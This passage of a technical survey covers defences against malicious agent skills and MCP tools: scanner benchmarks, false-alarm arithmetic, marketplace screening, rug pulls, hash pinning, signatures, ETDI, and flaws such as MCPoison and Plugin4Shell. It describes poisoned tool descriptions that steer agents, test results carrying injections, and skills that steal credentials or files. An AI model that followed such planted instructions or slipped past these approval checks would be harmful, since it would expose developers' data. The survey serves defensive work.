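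It detected 97 percent of the attacks in a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and 87 percent of real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Ji and colleagues also found that attackers could get most malicious skills past existing scanners by changing how the skills looked without changing what they did. Running a skill helps here because the attack still depends on the harmful action happening.

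AgentSpy monitors an agent while it uses a skill to complete a real task. It records every program, file access and network connection, and applies fixed rules, such as one against reading private keys. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. Even if those runs were independent, by the rule of three the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The two systems also depend on lists of what is sensitive or trusted, so the check for leaks could miss data sent through a trusted file-sharing site.

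Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much a sandbox adds to a model's reading. They gave the same group of models different evidence about the 140 skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record lowered both error rates. Rule matches alone made the models too reluctant to call a skill malicious, but they helped a little when the models also had the sandbox record.

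Part of the improvement may come from a stronger model reading the skill rather than from watching the skill run. Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox, with instructions to skip harmful actions and explain why, and weaker models then judged a record that included its explanations. The researchers tried to separate these comments from observed behaviour, but they didn't test how well Opus 4.8 could judge a skill just by reading it.

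### New attacks and new sources

Scanners can do well on familiar collections of skills and badly on others. Huang and colleagues examined this with MaliciousSkillBench (a different benchmark from MalSkillBench), which has 9,735 usable skills from eleven sources. In one test, the malicious skills came from attack families that were not in the training data. In the other, all the test skills came from three sources that were not in the training data.

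| Detector | Missed, new families | False alarms, new families | Missed, new sources | False alarms, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 36.0% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 5.4% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 27.9% | 0.7% | 57.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5, eight examples | 12.1% | 2.5% | 39.6% | 2.2% |
| SkillSpector, NVIDIA's rule scanner | 89.5% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 1.8% |

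SkillScreen could still detect new kinds of attack, but it flagged about eleven times as large a share of harmless skills when they came from new sources. It seems to have learned what harmless skills looked like in its training collection and flagged those written in other styles. If it were set to catch 99 percent of malicious skills, it would flag 22.6 percent of harmless ones in the first test and 50.5 percent in the second.

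Some of the change is due to the test itself. GPT-5.5 without examples had no training on either collection, yet it missed twice as many attacks in the second test, so those attacks were probably harder to recognise. The second test also had only two sources of harmless skills. One was a template whose harmless version showed free disk space and whose malicious version deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 copies of each version, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the harmless copies. The other source supplied skills that described security tools, and SkillScreen flagged 17 to 30 percent of those skills. SkillScreen might raise fewer false alarms in a marketplace with more ordinary skills.

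In MalSkillBench, using only real attacks changed the ranking of the scanners. VirusTotal caught 21.6 percent of all the malicious skills but 87.9 percent of the 703 real ones. It recognised the fake prerequisites in the dominant campaign very well, but caught only 9.1 percent of real skills that stole credentials by other means. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 86.6 percent on all the malicious skills to 74.0 percent on the real ones. The full benchmark is a better guide to future attacks, but it covers attack types equally, which doesn't reflect how often each one occurs today.

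Even the same scanner can give very different results. Without a model, Cisco's scanner missed 64.4 percent of malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 9 percent in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, where it also flagged 55 percent of harmless skills. They classified a skill as malicious if it triggered even one alert, which probably explains some of the difference. With a small local model, Qwen3 8B, the scanner missed 15 percent of malicious skills and flagged 67 percent of harmless ones. Anyone comparing scanners therefore needs to know the threshold, model and test skills behind each error rate.

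### Why most alarms can be false

Because malicious skills are rare, a scanner with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the skills it flags. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

```
correct share = r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) )
```

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90 percent of the malicious skills raises 45 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,950 harmless skills, it raises about 498 false alarms. Only 45 of the 543 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct.

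This table applies measured rates to the same imaginary marketplace:

| Detector and source of its rates | True alarms | False alarms | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode, MalSkillBench | 49 | 2,331 | 2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, MalSkillBench | 43 | 1,542 | 3% |
| VirusTotal, MalSkillBench | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| SkillScreen, new attack families | 48 | 328 | 13% |
| SkillScreen, new sources | 49 | 3,582 | 1% |
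| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 43 | 829 | 5% |
| SkillDetonate, 150-skill benchmark | 49 | 199 | 20% |

VirusTotal has the highest share of correct alarms but misses 39 of the 50 malicious skills. That share depends on only four false alarms among skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening. If that screening resembled VirusTotal's, it would have removed many of the skills VirusTotal might wrongly flag. The false-alarm rate for the system by Truong-Le and colleagues is also uncertain, because 5 false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 18 percent.

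The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the assumption of 50 malicious skills. At the confirmed rate in the registry study, 16 of the 10,000 skills would be malicious, and only 3 percent of the illustrative scanner's alarms would be correct. According to Guo and colleagues, the security company Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub. If each payload was in a separate skill, 10,000 skills would contain about 190 malicious ones, and 26 percent of the alarms would be correct.

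A second check can remove many false alarms. If the marketplace ran all 543 flagged skills through a sandbox with SkillDetonate's measured rates, about 44 true and 10 false alarms would remain, so 81 percent would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a legitimate security tool is likely to trigger both. In the registry study, 605 of the 4,130 candidates that the researchers didn't confirm (14.6 percent) had behaved suspiciously in the sandbox. At that rate, about 73 false alarms would remain instead of 10, and most alarms would still be wrong.

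A human reviewer could manage either number. The danger is greater when a scanner shows its warnings directly to developers, because most of the warnings would be false and developers might learn to click through them, as they do with approval prompts.

### What marketplaces check

In January 2026, no vendor ran a central registry of all the skills for its agent, according to Liu and colleagues. The registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com collected descriptions from public GitHub repositories and did not vet the skills, so a publisher could list one without anyone reviewing its code. After the researchers reported the 157 malicious skills, the registries eventually removed or delisted all of them.

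ClawHub had some form of security screening by the middle of 2026, when Guo and colleagues used it as one reason to treat 4,000 popular skills as harmless. They don't describe what the screening examined or how many attacks it caught. They also found all 703 of their real malicious skills through ClawHub repositories, including some that had disappeared from the marketplace and remained only in the repositories' history. Attackers may have published many of these before screening started, so the number doesn't measure how well the screening works.

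This evidence doesn't show what any marketplace checks in December 2026, so developers should treat a listing as unreviewed unless the marketplace states which checks the skill passed, whether they included its scripts, and which version they covered. The version matters because the publisher can change the skill after the check.

The number of skills limits how thoroughly a marketplace can check them. By mid-2026, skillsmp.com listed more than 1.6 million. A false-positive rate of 5 percent would produce about 80,000 false alarms, far too many to review by hand. On the hardware its designers used, SkillScreen could score that many SKILL.md files in about five days. The sandbox used by Truong-Le and colleagues allows up to five minutes per skill, so running them all could take up to 15 years of machine time, although a marketplace could run many sandboxes at once. A sensible approach would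 be to scan every skill quickly and run only the suspicious or most popular ones in a sandbox.

Marketplaces can also compare skills with each other, which a developer examining one skill can't do. A search for repeated text would have linked the 85 skills that shared 26 lines. Comparing the presentation skill with the original would have reduced the review from 487 lines to three. Neither check needs a model to interpret the whole skill, and a publisher couldn't avoid either one just by giving the skill a harmless description.

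## Detecting changes to tools and skills after approval

A developer or marketplace can only check a tool's current version. In a rug pull, the publisher gets a harmless version approved and changes it afterwards. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the invented example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool with permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its operator alters the code on the server so the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The name and version number stay the same, so the user never sees a new approval prompt.

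### Pinning a definition

The usual defence is pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version.

1. When the user approves a tool, the harness writes its definition in a standard form, for example with the fields in alphabetical order and no spare spaces. Without this step, two copies with the same content could look different.
2. The harness calculates a hash of that text and stores it with the approval. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same number.
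3. Each time the harness loads the tool, it repeats the calculation on the definition the server has just sent.
4. If the two hashes match, the harness loads the tool. If they differ, it keeps the new definition out of the context and asks the user again.

If *d*₀ is the approved definition, *d* the one received later and *H* the hash function, the test is

```
H(standard form of d) = H(standard form of d₀)
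```

The harness has to compare a tool's current hash with the approved one before the model reads the definition, because a poisoned description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The hash has to cover every field the model reads, including parameter descriptions and annotations. The harness should also hash the list of tools. Otherwise, a server could add a new tool with a poisoned description without changing the hash of any approved tool.

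### A changed sentence and a changed server

Suppose a developer has approved a tool called "run_tests". With only two fields, its standard form is

```
{"description":"Runs the tests and returns the failures.","name":"run_tests"}
```

The table shows two later changes. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Event | Description | What the server does | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | "Runs the tests and returns the failures." | Runs the tests | 4f1c… | Harness stores the hash |
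| The publisher adds a sentence | The same, plus "Call this tool before editing any file." | Runs the tests | b27e… | Harness asks again |
| The publisher changes only the server | The original | Runs the tests and keeps a copy of the project | 4f1c… | Harness loads the tool |

If the harness compares a tool's current definition with the approved one, adding a sentence to the definition triggers a new approval prompt, even though the sentence may be honest advice. The harness does not detect a server that starts stealing copies of the user's project while leaving the definition unchanged. The server could also start returning test results that contain an injection.

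The harness can also hash the server program itself if it runs on the developer's own machine, but not if it runs elsewhere. Red Hat (2026) points out that changing what an MCP server returns requires no commit or review and triggers no automated build check, so a plugin that pins only the server's address still depends on whoever runs the server.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of its inputs and outputs, to the tool definition. This would expose a new parameter or a new kind of result. But a server can copy files without changing either, and the wallpaper tool in their example could probably cause harm without a change to the contract.

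### Approvals that outlived the approved version

Pinning works only if the harness compares the right fields, including the command an MCP server runs. In August 2025, the security company Check Point described MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), a flaw in Cursor. After a user approved an MCP server in a project's configuration, Cursor kept trusting the entry even if someone later changed its command. Cursor 1.3 fixed this by asking for approval again whenever an entry changes. The fix helps less if a project can approve its own servers, which Adversa AI found was possible in Cursor's command-line version in 2026.

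A plugin is a package that can contain skills and MCP server settings. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, an exact version of its code that Git identifies by a hash. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported a vulnerability, Plugin4Shell, that could cause four coding agents to install different code even when the plugin was pinned correctly and the pin appeared intact (AIR's *Plugin4Shell*). The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't verify that they had received it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

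| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google has deprecated it |

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, from ilsoftware.it, reports GitHub's response that its own platform blocks the technique and the researchers' reply that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Google directs Gemini CLI users to its newer tool, Antigravity.

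Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. The Codex changelog describes the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention it, so developers who use those notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry. None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September.

The mistake resembles GhostApproval, in which the approval prompt showed a link's name and the harness edited the file the link pointed to. In both cases, the software checked what it requested instead of what it received. A harness can avoid this by identifying the code it downloaded just before running it.

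Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could reach an existing installation without any action by the user. The fixes ensure that the agent installs the commit the marketplace chose, but with automatic updates, the marketplace still decides which new versions to accept, and the user doesn't see them before they are installed.

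### What a signature adds

A stored hash can't show who wrote the first version of a tool, so if a developer approves an impostor's tool, later hash checks will keep accepting it as long as it doesn't change.

A publisher can digitally sign a tool's definition with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The harness can therefore identify the publisher before the user approves the tool, and check whether an update comes from the same publisher.

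Requiring a skill's updates to be signed with the original maintainer's key would help against takeovers. Help Net Security reports that AIR found 925 skills in active use, reaching 134,000 agents, that had been hijacked from their original maintainers. Someone who gains control of a repository but not the maintainer's key can't sign a new version with that key, so the harness would reject it.

A signature offers much less protection against a publisher who planned the rug pull from the start, because that publisher can also sign the harmful version. The harness also has to obtain the genuine public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the application or keeping them in a trusted registry, both of which require maintenance.

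### ETDI's signed and versioned definitions

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is a proposed extension to MCP that combines signatures with pinning. A publisher signs the whole definition, including its name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The MCP client then does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
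2. It looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the content with the stored hash. A difference counts as tampering, and the client asks the user to approve the tool again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for approval. If the version is older, it follows a policy that can allow it, warn the user or block it.
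5. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

The third step is surprisingly lenient. ETDI definitions are supposed to be immutable, so a publisher who signs two different texts under one version number has broken the rules. A stricter client would refuse the tool instead of prompting the user, who may approve it out of habit.

ETDI can also use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service. Each permission, such as reading a calendar, is called a scope. An identity provider that the client trusts issues a token tied to one tool, one version and a list of scopes. If a new version needs another scope, the user has to approve it. The provider can also revoke the token if the tool turns out to be malicious. Even if the server's code changes silently, any service that checks the token should refuse requests outside the approved scopes. But a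 program doesn't need a token to read files on the developer's own disk, so scopes wouldn't prevent the theft of local documents.

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible. They didn't measure how many rug pulls it stops or how often users would have to approve ordinary updates.

### A trust schema for skills

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a similar scheme for skills and goes further by limiting what a signed skill may do. A skill is a triple

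```
Skill = (M, content, σ)
```

where *content* is the SKILL.md file with its scripts, *σ* is a signature over everything else, and *M* is a manifest. The manifest states the skill's security classification, its declared capabilities, its signer, its version and a verification level. The runtime, the part of the harness that loads skills, takes each one through seven steps and stops if any of them fails:

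1. Read the manifest and reject it if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present.
2. Find the signer in a list of trusted keys.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and the content.
4. Check that the signer may sign skills with this classification.
5. Check that the user may load skills with this classification.
6. Check that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
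7. Register the declared capabilities with the gate that controls the agent's actions.

The version number can only increase. Once the runtime has seen version 5, it rejects version 4, even though its signature is valid. This prevents an attacker from bringing back an old version with a known weakness. The agent also can't change a loaded skill during a session. An approved edit creates a new skill that needs its own verification.

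By default a skill is "unverified", and a person must approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using it. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared capabilities, so the runtime no longer requires approval for those. A "tested" skill has also passed a trial with agents instructed to be destructive. The top level, "formal", requires a mathematical proof, and Metere describes it as an aspiration.

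Suppose a skill for repairing tests declares that it reads and writes project files and runs the test program. An update then makes it send the configuration file to an outside address. If the publisher leaves this new capability out of the manifest, the gate should intervene when the agent tries to send the file. If the publisher declares it, a reviewer can see that a skill for repairing tests now requests network access. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gate denies undeclared capabilities or may ask a person about them.

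Metere drew the schema from enclawed, a working open-source framework, and reports two sets of tests. In the larger set, of 27,000 simulated runs, a check compared the log of approved actions with the files that had changed. It caught every deliberate fault and raised no false alarms, but a perfect score was almost guaranteed because every fault made the log and the files disagree. Neither set measured whether the schema's loading steps catch an altered or wrongly signed skill. The check also accepts harmful content written to an approved file, so it would miss the edit to the signing key in the earlier example.

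### Dependencies outside the pinned folder

A skill's folder is often only part of the software that runs. A script can download a package when it starts, and the instructions can call another skill or a remote service. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises version 1.3 of a skill to pay one supplier. The skill relies on a helper skill, then at version 2.1, but doesn't specify a version. The helper's publisher later releases version 2.2, which changes the recipient of the payment, while the main skill's folder, hash and signature are all still correct.

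Their system, ClosureBound, pins the skill together with everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. It represents them as a graph. The nodes are the skill's instructions and files and the packages, tools, models, services and other skills it uses. The links record how each one uses another. Leaving out the treatment of circular dependencies, the approved hash is

```
ρ = H( main skill, hashes of all nodes, hashes of all links )
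```

The links matter because a list of parts would be the same whether a skill used a package directly or only through a sandboxed helper. In the payment example, the helper's new version changes the hash of its node and therefore *ρ*, so the old approval no longer applies.

ClosureBound recalculates *ρ* just before an action takes lasting effect, because a dependency can change after the skill has loaded. If it can't determine the exact version of something that matters, it refuses the action. It also ties the approval to a specific effect, in this case one payment to one supplier, so the agent can't reuse the approval to make a different payment through the shell.

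Finding all the dependencies is the hard part. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills, of which 526 came with additional files. Only 21 of the 526 explicitly named all their files. Another 67 contained links to something outside the skill's folder, and none used a dedicated field to declare its dependencies. A harness that enforced ClosureBound strictly would probably refuse many ordinary skills until their publishers documented them better.

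The researchers proved several properties of the design, assuming the system finds every relevant dependency and controls every route to a protected action. Their small implementation gave the expected result in 40 prepared cases, and a search through 84,608 possible states of a simplified model found no violation. They haven't tested ClosureBound with a production agent or against real attacks. ClosureBound also can't detect a remote service that changes its behavior while presenting the same evidence about its version, which is the problem in the third row of the "run_tests" table.

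### What MCP and the coding agents require

In March 2026, MCP had no mandatory way to verify a server's identity or the integrity of its content, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Clients trusted a server based on its web address or its location on disk.

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes pinning somewhat easier. Zhu and Wang explain that tool lists are now deterministic, which should reduce meaningless differences between loads, and that login credentials are tied to their issuer. A server can also state how long a client may reuse a list. They warn that this time limit is only a caching hint and doesn't show that an old approval covers a later version. They mention no requirement to hash definitions or to ask the user again after a change.

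The Agent Skills specification requires only a name and a description, so a skill can comply without a version number, hash or signature. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's developer published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, in August 2026. A shared format would be a sensible place to require pins, but each agent still has to enforce them, as Plugin4Shell shows.

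Coding agents have some of these checks built in. Codex's review of project hooks does not cover the scripts the hooks refer to, which is the kind of gap ClosureBound is meant to close. Neither that review nor the fixes for Plugin4Shell shows whether a remote MCP server still behaves as it did when the user approved it.

### Why an unchanged tool can still be harmful

A malicious tool that never changes will pass every integrity check. Metere points out that a signature shows that someone endorsed a skill at some point, not that the skill behaves as its manifest claims. If the publisher of the 85 malicious skills in the registry study had signed them, the signatures would have been valid, but a marketplace could later have blocked all 85 by revoking one key.

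Pinning also keeps unintentional flaws in place when a developer refuses every change, because a security fix changes the hash just as an attack does. Accepting every change, however, gives no protection against attacks.

Frequent updates make careless approval more likely. A developer with 90 tools whose definitions each change once every three months would get about one approval prompt a day, not counting dependencies. The prompt should show only what changed. ClosureBound's design does this by listing the components and effects that differ. A scanner could also examine the changed text first, so that a corrected spelling doesn't look as urgent as a new instruction to read a password file.
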